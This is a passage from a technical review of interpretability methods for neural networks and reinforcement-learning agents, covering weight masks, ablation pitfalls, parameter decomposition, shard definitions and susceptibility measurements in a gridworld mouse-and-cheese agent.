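The team then inverted the mask, which removes the selected weights and keeps the rest. In one experiment, a network learned to add two separate pairs of numbers. The mask for the first pair preserved perfect accuracy on that pair and reduced accuracy on the second to 1%. In a recurrent network, inverting the mask reduced accuracy on the first pair to 2% and left the second at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, in two separate sets of weights. The separation was less clean in a network without recurrence, where accuracy with the inverted mask was 20% on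 the first pair and 94% on the second.

Separate modules can therefore perform the same computation on different inputs. This may also be true of the grid agents, since moving towards a target requires much the same computation on either axis.

Researchers still use learned masks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies a version of them to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement-learning agents. Its networks estimate the future reward of each action and take an extra input that specifies the target. One network collected objects of four colours in MiniGrid, and another steered a simulated underwater vehicle towards different species, such as crabs or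 octopuses. For each target, the researchers trained a mask to reproduce the full network's estimates with fewer weights.

Of the weights needed for at least one target, 96.8% in MiniGrid and 98.2% in the underwater simulator were needed for every target. About 1.5% were needed for only one target, and over 80% of those led directly from the inputs that specify the target. These agents therefore seem to have one navigation system that they can direct at different targets, rather than a separate module for each.

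That conclusion is provisional. Masking removed only 13% of the MiniGrid network's weights, and a stronger penalty might have shown that some of the shared weights were unnecessary. The underwater agent performed poorly even before masking, and masking for one species didn't make it noticeably worse at finding the others. The team didn't test the effect of removing connections at random, and leaves that check to future work.

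Mask training might also create a function instead of finding one. Liu, Laux and colleagues cite earlier research that obtained accurate networks just by pruning ones with random weights. Inverting the mask helps to rule this out, because removing the selected weights should do little harm if the network never used them for the function. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) raises the deeper objection that masks with values between 0 and 1 favour mechanisms that line up with single weights or neurons, which training doesn't necessarily produce.

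### How ablation can mislead

Setting parameters to −50 can produce activations that later layers never received in training. Any resulting change in behaviour may reflect how those layers respond to unfamiliar inputs rather than what the module normally contributes. The risk is smaller in the grid agents, whose modules extend to the outputs and leave little downstream to disrupt, than in a larger network, where one module may feed several others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a wide range of interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This shift is only sometimes harmless, so an analyst has to check each case.

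The size of an edit also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that fixing a component at zero and fixing it at its average value are different doses of the same treatment. Soligo and colleagues tried two rather extreme doses. Gradually scaling a module's weights from their trained values down to zero would show whether its axis fades smoothly or fails only when the edit becomes large.

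Other parts of a network can also compensate for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer, which moves information between words, increases the effect of another. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) used an artificial system that the researchers had built, so they knew how it was organised. Some functions had two redundant components, so removing either one did little, while removing both eliminated the function. Testing the components one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Testing pairs solves this problem, but ten modules make 45 pairs, and some functions may have more than one backup. Compensation is less likely in the heavily pruned grid agents, which have few connections to spare.

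A test can also fail because the analyst removes neurons when the functions lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. This happened in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, where even a search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks raised the double-dissociation score only to 0.08.

Ablating a module can change behaviour even if that module does not choose the agent's actions. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 240 networks trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. Each had a controller, two action modules and two intermediate modules. The policy went directly from the controller to the action modules. The intermediate modules acted as a drain that set how much of the controller's signal reached the actions, and the policy depended on that level.

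The label given to a module also depends on what the experimenter measures. Soligo and colleagues counted moves by axis, combining "up" with "down" and "left" with "right", so their main results would hide a module that controlled just one direction. A module that identified the correct key would show up as a general loss of success. "Left-right module" is a reasonable summary of their results, but those results don't rule out other functions.

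One safeguard is to group the effects before naming them. Han and colleagues clustered tasks by the neurons the tasks shared, without using the four domain labels, and the clusters matched the domains with an Adjusted Rand Index of 0.78. An analyst could similarly record many aspects of an agent's behaviour, such as collisions, hesitations and choices between keys, and see which change together when each module is disabled.

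### Replacing activations

For more complex networks, Soligo and colleagues suggest changing activations instead of parameters, because later layers may need a module's outputs to stay within their usual range. They did not test this, but their agents would suit the kind of resampling that Mini and colleagues used on the cheese channels. For example, if the target is above and to the left of the agent, the experimenter could run the network on a second state, with the target below and to the right, and copy only the left-right module's activations into the first run. If the label is correct, the agent should now move up or right. If it starts moving down, the module also carries vertical information.

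Replacing a module's activations with those copied from a second state is a sharper test than disabling the module, because it checks for a predicted new behaviour rather than just the loss of an old one. The network also produces the copied activations in normal use, although they may form an unfamiliar combination with the rest. For example, if the second state has an obstacle beside the agent, the copied activations may reflect an obstacle that the other modules' activations don't. The choice of replacement doesn't always matter much, since Han and colleagues got similar results when they set activations to zero or to their averages.

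As in the cheese mazes, the experimenter must still know which feature to vary and be able to produce a suitable second state. That is much easier when the inputs are coordinates than when they are images.

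## Splitting a network's parameters into mechanisms

Community detection puts each neuron in one module, but a neuron can take part in several mechanisms, and some networks compute more functions than they have neurons. Parameter decomposition instead writes a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few for any one input. Researchers have used it to recover known mechanisms in toy networks and to decompose a small language model, but they don't appear to have tried it on a reinforcement-learning agent.

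### Two mechanisms that share a neuron

One example is a network with three hidden neurons and two non-negative inputs, $x$ and $y$, that are rarely both positive. Input $x$ feeds $h_1$ and $h_2$, input $y$ feeds $h_2$ and $h_3$, and all four weights are 1. The outputs are $a_1=2h_1+h_2-h_3$ and $a_2=-h_1+h_2+2h_3$. When $x=1$ and $y=0$, the hidden activations are (1, 1, 0) and the outputs are (3, 0). When $x=0$ and $y=1$, the outputs are (0, 3). The network therefore computes two separate functions, $3x$ and $3y$.

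Both functions use $h_2$. Deleting it changes the outputs from (3, 0) to (2, −1) in the first case and from (0, 3) to (−1, 2) in the second, so an ablation test would suggest a single tangled mechanism. The input weights, however, split cleanly into two matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the first matrix from the weights removes the response to $x$ and leaves the response to $y$ exactly as it was.

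Each weight here still belongs to one mechanism, so the weight masks that Csordás and colleagues trained could also separate the two. Masks fail if the network instead receives $x+y$ and $x-y$ as inputs. The weight from $x-y$ to $h_2$ is then 0, because one mechanism contributes +0.5 and the other −0.5. A mask can only keep or remove that zero, but splitting the weight into a sum of components can recover the +0.5 and the −0.5.

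Many other sums would give the same weights. The whole matrix could be one component, but that leaves nothing simpler to study. Each neuron's incoming weights could be a separate component, but then the network needs two components to respond to $x$ alone, when one would be enough. A good decomposition therefore has to add up to the original parameters, use few components per input, and keep each component simple.

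### Attribution-based decomposition

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues turned these three requirements into a training procedure in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, published in January 2025. They start with random components $P_c$ and adjust them to reduce three losses:

$$\text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\sum_c P_c\Big),\qquad D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big),\qquad \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

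The first compares the sum of the components with the network's parameters $\theta^*$. To calculate the second, the procedure runs the original network and estimates how much each component contributed to the output. The estimate is roughly the component multiplied by the gradient of the output, as Lee Sharkey, who worked on the method, explained in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP. The procedure keeps only the components with the highest estimates, adds them up to get $\kappa(x)$, and trains this reduced network to give the same output as the original.

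The third loss applies only to the components in use, for which $s_c(x)=1$. It penalises the singular values $\lambda$ of their matrices, which pushes each matrix towards low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and both matrices on the right of the toy equation have rank one.

The main test was a network that computes $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The team trained 130 components, because some usually fall out of use, and obtained one for each of the 100 functions. They then deleted half the components at random. The output barely changed if they kept the components that matched the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they deleted those too. A few components partly handled a second function. The method also worked when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers, although more components then combined two functions.

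On a smaller network that stores five features in two dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too small. The method's practical problems are more serious. Each component is as large as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. The analyst must also choose the number of components in advance, and getting the right answer often took extensive tuning. Finally, the method uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and this first-order approximation can be poor.

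### Stochastic decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced the parts that caused these problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents $U_cV_c^\top$, where $V_c$ is the direction the subcomponent reads from and $U_c$ is the direction it writes to. This saves a lot of memory. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one subcomponent of it takes only 3,840 numbers to store.

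They also dropped the gradient estimate and the fixed number of active components. A small network attached to each subcomponent predicts its causal importance $g_c(x)$, which runs from 0 if the subcomponent can be removed for input $x$ without changing the output to 1 if it must stay. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random amount:

$$W'(x)=\sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)r_c,$$

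where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The masked network must still reproduce the original output, while a penalty on $\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p$ pushes every importance towards 0. In the toy network, when only $x$ is active, the second matrix can have an importance of 0 because scaling it by any amount changes nothing. If the first matrix had an importance of 0, the masks would shrink the output at random, and the resulting error would push its importance back up.

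The new method recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks with less tuning, and the sizes of the components in the feature-storing networks were within about 3% of the correct values. It also handled a network with 51 neurons in three layers computing 102 functions, where the older method had struggled. The penalty on importance still needed tuning. When it was too weak, several subcomponents responded to the same input, and when it was too strong, the importances fell well below 1 and the outputs no longer matched the original network's.

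Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to language models by letting a subcomponent's importance depend on the surrounding words. They decomposed GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing one or two directions linked to an athlete's name sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport but had little effect on the other sentence.

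Training on only two sentences leaves most of the network unused and can write new computations into the idle components, which then provide no information about the original model. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time. Decomposing an agent from a handful of observed situations would carry the same risk.

### Adversarial decomposition

Random masks can miss rare but damaging combinations. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, so the shifts cancel when all of them are in place. Random masks typically leave a shift of about 0.09, which is small enough to overlook. Deleting only the 500 that push downwards leaves a shift of 5.

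Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore use gradient ascent at each training step to search for the masks, or amounts of ablation, that most disrupt the output. The decomposition must then preserve the output under those masks. The search can ablate only subcomponents with low predicted importance. The team also kept the random masks as a second test.

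They also fixed a fault in the measure of simplicity, which allowed a single rank-one subcomponent to do two unrelated jobs, for example one when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. A new penalty discourages this by growing slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is needed. For a subcomponent fully needed $n$ times in a batch, it is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. One subcomponent needed eight times gives 25.4, while two needed four times each give 18.6 in total, so the penalty favors separating the jobs.

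The team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the layers that convert words to and from activations. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Many of the subcomponents respond to recognisable things, such as opening brackets or forms of the verb "to be".

The account of the model is far from complete. Deleting everything that the importance predictions mark as unneeded leaves a model that predicts text only about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also resists only short attacks. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. Complete resistance may be an unrealistic requirement, since an attacker can always combine many tiny,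 accidental effects in a large network, as in the example with 1,000 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

In one experiment, a model had to predict the bracket that closes an expression. When the researchers deleted everything that seemed unnecessary, 14 subcomponents were enough to produce the right answer. Those 14 failed completely under adversarial masks, and a set that survived the masks had 158. A group of subcomponents that can produce a behaviour by itself in an ablation test may therefore be much smaller than the group the network actually uses.

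The team also edited the model by hand, overwriting the direction that one subcomponent writes to so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This largely worked. They had chosen the example because it looked easy, however, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Still, they correctly predicted a new behaviour from what they thought the subcomponent did.

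### Whether the components are unique

Two of these methods give different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the neurons' input weights into one component per function. For the output weights, attribution-based decomposition again found roughly one component per function, while stochastic decomposition found 50 subcomponents that are needed together whatever the input, so they are effectively one component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier, attribution-based result came from keeping the wrong number of components. Their stochastic decomposition matches the original network more closely, so they are probably right, but they hadn't been sure beforehand which answer was correct. For a real agent, there would be no known answer to check the results against.

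The division of that block into 50 subcomponents is arbitrary. Many other sets of 50 directions add up to the same matrix, and since the network always needs the whole set, the training doesn't favour one set over another. An analyst should therefore label the block as a whole rather than its individual subcomponents.

When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents available for the language model from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Methods that decompose activations, by contrast, found more features as more were made available. The stable count makes it less likely that the subcomponents are artefacts of how many were made available, although two runs could have the same count and still divide the model differently.

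Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms takes a further clustering step, whose main setting the team didn't tune carefully. Parameter decomposition does avoid one weakness of clustering neurons by their weights, which is that rescaling a ReLU neuron can change a module's isolation. In parameter decomposition, the same rescaling only turns each rank-one piece into another with the same effect on the output.

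Sharkey told Filan he was undecided on whether a naturally trained network has a true decomposition. The best decomposition may just be the shortest adequate description of the network. Such a description would still help predict what an intervention will do, but it would weaken any claim that an agent contains a specific number of goals.

### Shards as directions in parameter space

A related method works on gradients instead of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, compare a network's output on each input with its output on another input chosen at random. They calculate the gradient of the difference, which shows how changing each parameter would move the first output towards or away from the second. They then learn a set of directions in parameter space such that each gradient is approximately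 a combination of a few of them.

In a toy network where ten functions shared five neurons, each direction matched one function, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. The error was higher in real networks, at 40% for one attention block of a small story-writing model and 23% for one block of an image classifier. Most of the story model's 100 directions seemed to have a recognisable role, such as detecting a certain phrase, but 40% of the image classifier's directions were never used and many of the rest were hard to interpret. The team chose most of the settings for these two networks fairly arbitrarily. Even a perfect result would leave the sign of each direction undetermined, because a direction and its opposite reconstruct the gradients equally well.

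Training an agent also moves its parameters along gradients, and this is the basis of Jacob Drori's proposal in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. He starts from Pope and Turner's definition of a shard as contextually activated computations that are "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events", and makes it concrete in four steps:

1. Treat the contextually activated computations as directions in parameter space.
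2. Replace "reinforcement events" with the updates that reinforcement learning makes to the parameters.
3. Call two updates similar if they fall in the same cluster, and let an update belong to several clusters.
4. Find the clusters with a sparse autoencoder, a network that would learn to rebuild each update from a few vectors out of a large dictionary.

Each update $\Delta\theta_t$ then becomes a sum

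$$\Delta\theta_t\approx\sum_k z_{t,k}\,d_k$$

in which most of the coefficients $z_{t,k}$ are zero. Each dictionary vector $d_k$ is a shard. For the battery-seeking robot, one vector might recur in updates that follow success in corridors, and another in updates that follow success in open rooms.

Drori describes these choices as somewhat arbitrary and expects practical problems. The maze-solving network has 3.5 million parameters, so storing 10,000 updates at four bytes per number would take 140 gigabytes, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 1,000 dictionary vectors would have about 7 billion parameters. He suggests storing only recent updates or studying part of the network, and using the low-rank directions of Chrisman and colleagues to shrink the autoencoder. There may also be no small set of vectors that can reconstruct the updates, but he is hopeful because other researchers found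 that reinforcement learning makes very sparse changes to pretrained language models. That evidence may not apply to an agent trained from scratch, which has no existing circuits to strengthen.

Drori's post reports no experiment. It ends with the suggestion that "maybe someone should try", and nobody appears to have published an attempt.

The definition also has gaps that an experiment would have to fill. One PPO update averages over many steps and often many episodes, so it can mix several kinds of reinforcement event. The same event may produce different updates early and late in training, because the network has changed in between. Most importantly, a direction that training often moved along need not correspond to anything that switches on in particular situations. Testing this would require subtracting the vector from the trained agent's parameters. Even then, the vector might represent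 better perception of batteries rather than a tendency to approach them.

### What it would take to decompose a policy

No published work seems to apply any of these methods to a reinforcement-learning policy. Bushnaq and colleagues name vision, multimodal and biological models as the next candidates, and the team wrote in a May 2026 LessWrong post that the approach was "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. The closest work is a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, which fine-tuned the same 67-million-parameter language model through its subcomponents. Performance improved when the author trained just the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This suggests that researchers could describe the changes training makes in terms of components, as Drori's proposal requires.

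Size shouldn't be the obstacle, since the maze-solving network has about a twentieth as many parameters as that language model. A policy also outputs probabilities, so the same measure of divergence would work. The larger difficulty is that these methods separate two mechanisms by finding inputs that require only one of them. A LessWrong commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* pointed out that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all used on every input. An agent may have many such circuits. The grid agents that Soligo and colleagues trained usually need both their horizontal and vertical position to choose a move, so the method might group their two modules into one component.

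The choice of situations would matter just as much in the cheese mazes. In the training mazes, the mechanisms for reaching the cheese and reaching the corner would usually be active together, so the decomposition would need mazes where they lead to different moves. If it then produced separate components, deleting the cheese component should send the mouse to the corner without making it worse at navigating.

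## Measuring which layers respond to which starting situations

Susceptibilities measure how each part of a network, such as a layer, responds when one starting situation becomes slightly more common. The analyst chooses these parts in advance, whereas parameter decomposition is meant to discover them. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to follow a small agent through training. They found that the network responded differently to situations that its policy handled equally well, but their follow-up experiments only partly support their explanation.

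### From regret to susceptibility

The measurement begins with regret, which is the best possible expected return minus the expected return that a policy actually earns. An optimal policy has a regret of 0. Starting from the trained parameters $w^*$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample many parameter settings near $w^*$. The sampler picks a setting $w$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta G(w)}$, where $G(w)$ is its regret, multiplied by a factor that keeps it close to $w^*$. The number $n\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high regret.
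2. Sample again with every layer frozen except one, to see how much regret comes from changes to that layer alone.
3. At each sampled setting, calculate the regret for episodes that begin in one particular state $s$.
4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3 to see whether they rise and fall together.

The same samples serve every starting state, so there is no need to retrain the agent or sample again for each one.

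The average rise in regret in the first step gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex the solution is:

$$\lambda(w^*)\approx n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[G(w)]-G(w^*)\big).$$

When regret depends on a single parameter, the coefficient is 1/2 for $G=w^2$ and 1/4 for $G=w^4$, which is flatter near its minimum. A parameter with no effect on regret adds nothing to the coefficient. A high coefficient therefore means that many parameters need precise values. The second step gives a separate coefficient for each layer.

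The susceptibility of component $C$ to starting state $s$ is

$$\hat\chi_C(s)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(G(w)-G(w^*),\;G_s(w)-G(w)\big),$$

where $G_s$ is the regret from state $s$ and the first factor counts only changes to $C$. Suppose that two sampled changes to a layer raise overall regret by 0.01 and 0.03. If they raise the regret from $s$ by 0.02 and 0.06, the second factor is 0.01 and 0.03, and the susceptibility is −0.0001. If they don't affect the regret from $s$ at all, it is +0.0001.

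A negative value means that making $s$ more common would lower the layer's effective complexity, and a positive value means that it would raise it. In the negative case, the sampler would more strongly avoid settings that damage the layer, because they hurt performance from $s$ more than average. Effective complexity can change even when the true coefficient doesn't, as with $G=w^2$, where the true coefficient stays at 1/2 however steep the curve is. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that susceptibilities measure the shape of the regret function at a finite $n\beta$, and that the true coefficient doesn't vary smoothly.

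### A mouse that learns in three phases

The theory behind the method comes from Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They extended singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how idealised Bayesian learners trade accuracy against complexity, to reinforcement learning. The learner favours solutions with a low value of roughly

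$$n\beta\,G+\lambda\log n,$$

where $n$ is the amount of experience. For example, one policy might have a regret of 0.1 and a coefficient of 10, and another a regret of 0 and a coefficient of 30. With $\beta=1$, the learner prefers the simpler policy until $n$ reaches about 1,450, then switches to the better one. The theory therefore predicts sudden moves from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones.

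Both papers test the theory in an open 11 × 11 grid containing a mouse and a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and earns a reward, which is larger for shorter paths. The parameter $\alpha$ is the probability that the cheese appears on a random square; otherwise it appears in the top-left corner. The environment thus resembles the mazes in which Langosco and colleagues' mouse learned to head for a corner, but it is simpler. The network has about 197,000 parameters, and Elliott and colleagues split it into six components: three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and a final layer that chooses the action. They grouped the starting states by the mouse's position relative to the cheese, using four straight and four diagonal directions.

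With $\alpha=0.6$, training typically passes through three phases, each with a different pattern of susceptibilities.

In the first phase, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees. The last two layers account for most of the complexity. The susceptibilities are spread out for states where the mouse starts to the right of the cheese, below it, or both, and are close to zero for nearly all others. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a latent geometric "understanding" of the environment, since the policy doesn't yet distinguish these states. A simpler explanation is that a mouse that only moves up and left can reach the cheese only from those positions, and small changes to its policy would rarely bring it a reward from anywhere else. Any network with this policy would probably show the same split, even if nothing inside it represented the cheese's position.

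In the second phase, the mouse goes to the top-left corner by a shortest path, passing through the cheese if it can. This requires some information from the image, and the complexity of the convolutional blocks rises sharply. The same three groups of states have the most varied susceptibilities.

The third phase begins when the mouse learns to go straight to the cheese from anywhere. The other five groups of states suddenly form a second cloud with large positive susceptibilities, while the first three stay near or below zero. The policy now does about equally well from every direction, so behaviour alone would not reveal this division.

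Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network has kept a simple subroutine from the second phase for states where going to the corner already worked, and has added a more complex one for the rest. If so, the agent would still contain part of its old corner-seeking policy, even though it now always finds the cheese. That would be important for detecting hidden goals, but other explanations are possible.

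### Checks on the two clouds

The team also trained 101 agents with $\alpha=1$, so the cheese had no preferred position and the agents had no corner-seeking phase. Early in the third phase, 79% of these agents still had one or two straight directions with distinctly lower susceptibilities than the diagonals. The favoured direction varied between runs, and all four came up fairly often. Retraining from the same initial weights with different random episodes produced the same direction each time. A network can therefore treat some directions differently without having learned to seek a corner.

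The training distribution can influence which direction an agent favours. In one experiment, 20% of training episodes came from a special set where the mouse started directly to the right of the cheese. "Right" became the only favoured direction in 60 of 100 runs, compared with about 15% of runs under uniform training. Raising that share to 30% increased the count to 77.

The team used steering vectors for a test that didn't rely on sampling parameters. They recorded the activations with the cheese on one side of the mouse and then mirrored to the other, and added a growing multiple of the difference until the preferred move changed. They expected favoured directions to need a larger multiple because they assumed a more specialised mechanism would be harder to disrupt. This was true in 76% of 79 runs at the second fully connected layer. The effect was clear from the third convolutional block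 onwards, absent in the second, and slightly reversed in the first.

Steering with $\alpha=0.5$ also showed that susceptibilities capture only part of the difference between directions. States with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it were harder to steer in nearly all the runs. The push they required was larger by an average of 0.25 in the 41 runs where susceptibilities had distinguished those directions, and by 0.17 in the 63 runs where they hadn't.

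Another check compared susceptibilities with the average regret from each direction across the sampled parameter settings. Early in the third phase, directions with lower susceptibilities also had lower average regret, with rank correlations of 0.77 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.87 for $\alpha=0.6$. Elliott and colleagues present this as further evidence that the asymmetry is real, but a positive correlation is partly built into their published estimator, even though they drew fresh samples for the check. The estimator calculates the covariance from two sets of samples, one with a single layer free to change and one with the whole network free. One of its terms is the average regret from state $s$ in the second set, multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every state.

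Comparing agents with different histories gave little support to the inherited-subroutine idea. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a slightly different reward discount, 79 runs went through the corner-seeking phase and 25 skipped it. The two groups had different susceptibilities at the end of training, but the runs that skipped the phase had also spent longer in the third phase. When each run was measured 6,000 updates after entering the third phase, the difference was not statistically significant. In the steering test, the directional difference was larger in runs that had never sought the corner (0.193 against 0.111 when the third phase began), which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. Elliott and colleagues say that the old subroutine may be real but quickly erased, or that the two clouds may just be a temporary effect of the transition.

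Their most convincing practical result comes from the first phase. A few states where the mouse couldn't yet earn a reward still had noticeable susceptibilities, which formed streaks in the plots. In these states, the cheese is next to the top-left corner and the mouse starts along the adjoining wall. The team removed these states from training, about 20 of 14,520 starting states by a count of the grid. The share of runs that reached the third phase fell from 91% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image states at the opposite corner left it at 89%.

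The likely reason is that these states are easy to learn from early in training. The mouse ends up beside the cheese, so one accidental move right or down earns a reward. This explanation doesn't require any special structure in the network, but the susceptibilities did identify a few situations that had a large effect on later learning.

### Whether the network changes after the policy settles

During the third phase the mouse's behaviour hardly changes, but the two clouds move together and the overall spread of susceptibilities shrinks to about a seventh of its initial size, averaged over ten runs with $\alpha=0.6$. The local learning coefficient fell in 87 of 88 runs across three training set-ups. In the median run with $\alpha=1$ it ended the phase at 27% of its starting value. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training keeps simplifying the network and gradually removes the division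 between subroutines.

The fall in the coefficient is well established, but the explanation isn't. The team expected the coefficient to decline together with the distance between the clouds, the difference in average regret between directions, and the Hessian trace, which measures how sharply regret curves around the trained parameters. The Hessian trace fell in all 28 runs with $\alpha=1$ but in only 16 of 30 with $\alpha=0.5$. Within the third phase, the coefficient and the distance between the clouds had a correlation of 0.95, but any two quantities that fall steadily over time will be strongly correlated.

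The steering results are a bigger problem for the idea that the network merged its subroutines. By the end of training with $\alpha=1$, the susceptibility test found favoured directions in only 2 of 97 runs, compared with 80 of 101 early in the phase. If the subroutines had merged, the directions the network once favoured should have become as easy to steer as the others. Instead, the average difference in the required push grew from 0.076 to 0.127. The directions still differ in some way that susceptibilities no longer detect.

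Another possibility is that the policy is becoming more decisive. As the gap between the scores for the best move and the others grows, the same small change to the parameters alters the action probabilities less. Regret then becomes less sensitive to every layer, and the susceptibilities shrink even if the network's organisation stays the same. This probably isn't the full explanation, since the distance between the clouds also tended to fall relative to their width, though much less consistently. Elliott and colleagues say their data can't distinguish simplification from reorganisation without any change in complexity, or from a proportional decline in all the measures. But they have shown that the network's sensitivity to small parameter changes keeps evolving after its behaviour has settled.

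### Tests where the structure is better known

Researchers first applied the method to language models, where they could compare its results with earlier studies of the same network. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They treated each head as a component and, instead of varying starting states, made particular words or word fragments slightly more common in particular contexts. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers.

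The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. It explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads in the induction circuit, which continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text, from all the others. Three of the paper's four authors had helped identify these heads as the circuit in an earlier study, and the separation appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. This is stronger evidence of functional modules than any result from the mouse. It also shows that the division of interest may account for very little of the variation.

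For the mouse, the two clouds are groups of starting states, and the favoured directions usually appear in all six components. The convolutional blocks respond most strongly, but no layer specialises in one group of states. If the network contains two subroutines, they share the same layers, and finding them would require examining smaller components, such as individual channels.

In September 2026, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues tested the method on systems whose algorithms are known exactly (*Interpretability for Turing Machines*). They used machines that read a string one symbol at a time and follow a table to move between five states: a start state, two intermediate states, "accept" and "reject". All 38,019 machines gave the right answer on the same set of 28 short strings, accepting those that contained an A or a 0. Some sent accepted and rejected strings through separate intermediate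 states, while others used the same states for both.

To calculate susceptibilities, Snikkers and colleagues let each machine make occasional errors when looking up its next state. They treated the 15 adjustable entries in a machine's table as components and used the 28 strings in place of starting states. They proved that if a machine keeps the two kinds of string apart, certain blocks of the resulting 28 × 15 grid of susceptibilities must have a rank of at most 2. Changing an entry can't affect strings that never use it, so those blocks have very little independent variation. Applied to the estimated susceptibilities, this test classified all 38,019 machines correctly. The proof doesn't show that machines with mixed paths must fail the test, but every such machine in this set did.

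Susceptibilities can therefore distinguish between algorithms that behave identically on every tested input, which would be useful when two agents might have different goals. However, the test was much easier than a real case because each component was one entry in a readable table and the team knew in advance which kind of structure to look for. A policy network has no labelled states, and a layer with tens of thousands of parameters may take part in many mechanisms at once.

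### Using the method on other agents

The definition applies to any policy with smoothly adjustable parameters. It also lets the analyst vary the rewards or the rules of the environment instead of the starting states, although Elliott and colleagues tested only starting states. The theory requires that an optimal policy always earns the best possible return, which excludes most environments that involve chance. It also describes an idealised Bayesian learner, while the agents learned by policy gradients. Success in supervised learning gives some reason to hope that this difference doesn't matter much, but nobody has shown this.

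The analyst has to choose the components before taking any measurements, and each component needs its own samples. The team reports that measuring all six components at one point in training takes about 17 hours on a graphics card, compared with about four hours to train the agent. Sampling used roughly 9,000 of the 12,000 hours spent on the main experiments. The results may also depend on the sampling settings, which Elliott and colleagues chose to give well-behaved estimates of the learning coefficient. They did not systematically check whether the clouds still appear with other settings. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of these settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

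Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote both mouse papers and the language-model and Turing-machine studies, has also applied the method with colleagues to a language model with over a billion parameters, so network size is not the main obstacle. Each sample from a language model needs little more than one pass through the network, but in reinforcement learning each sample requires an estimate of regret, which normally means running the agent through many episodes. The mouse's grid was small enough to calculate regret exactly and test all 14,520 starting states. In a larger environment, the analyst could test only some starting states and could miss a mechanism that matters only in the others.

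## Reading plans and goals from activations

Researchers look for an agent's plan or destination in its activations, because susceptibilities measure how a layer responds to a starting situation but don't show what the layer represents. They can choose a concept, such as where the agent will turn next, and train a probe to read it. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features without a list of concepts, and then work out what the features mean. Probes have produced the stronger evidence so far. In one puzzle-playing agent, researchers used them to read a route many moves ahead, and could usually make the agent follow a new route by editing the one in its activations.

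### Looking for a plan in a Sokoban agent

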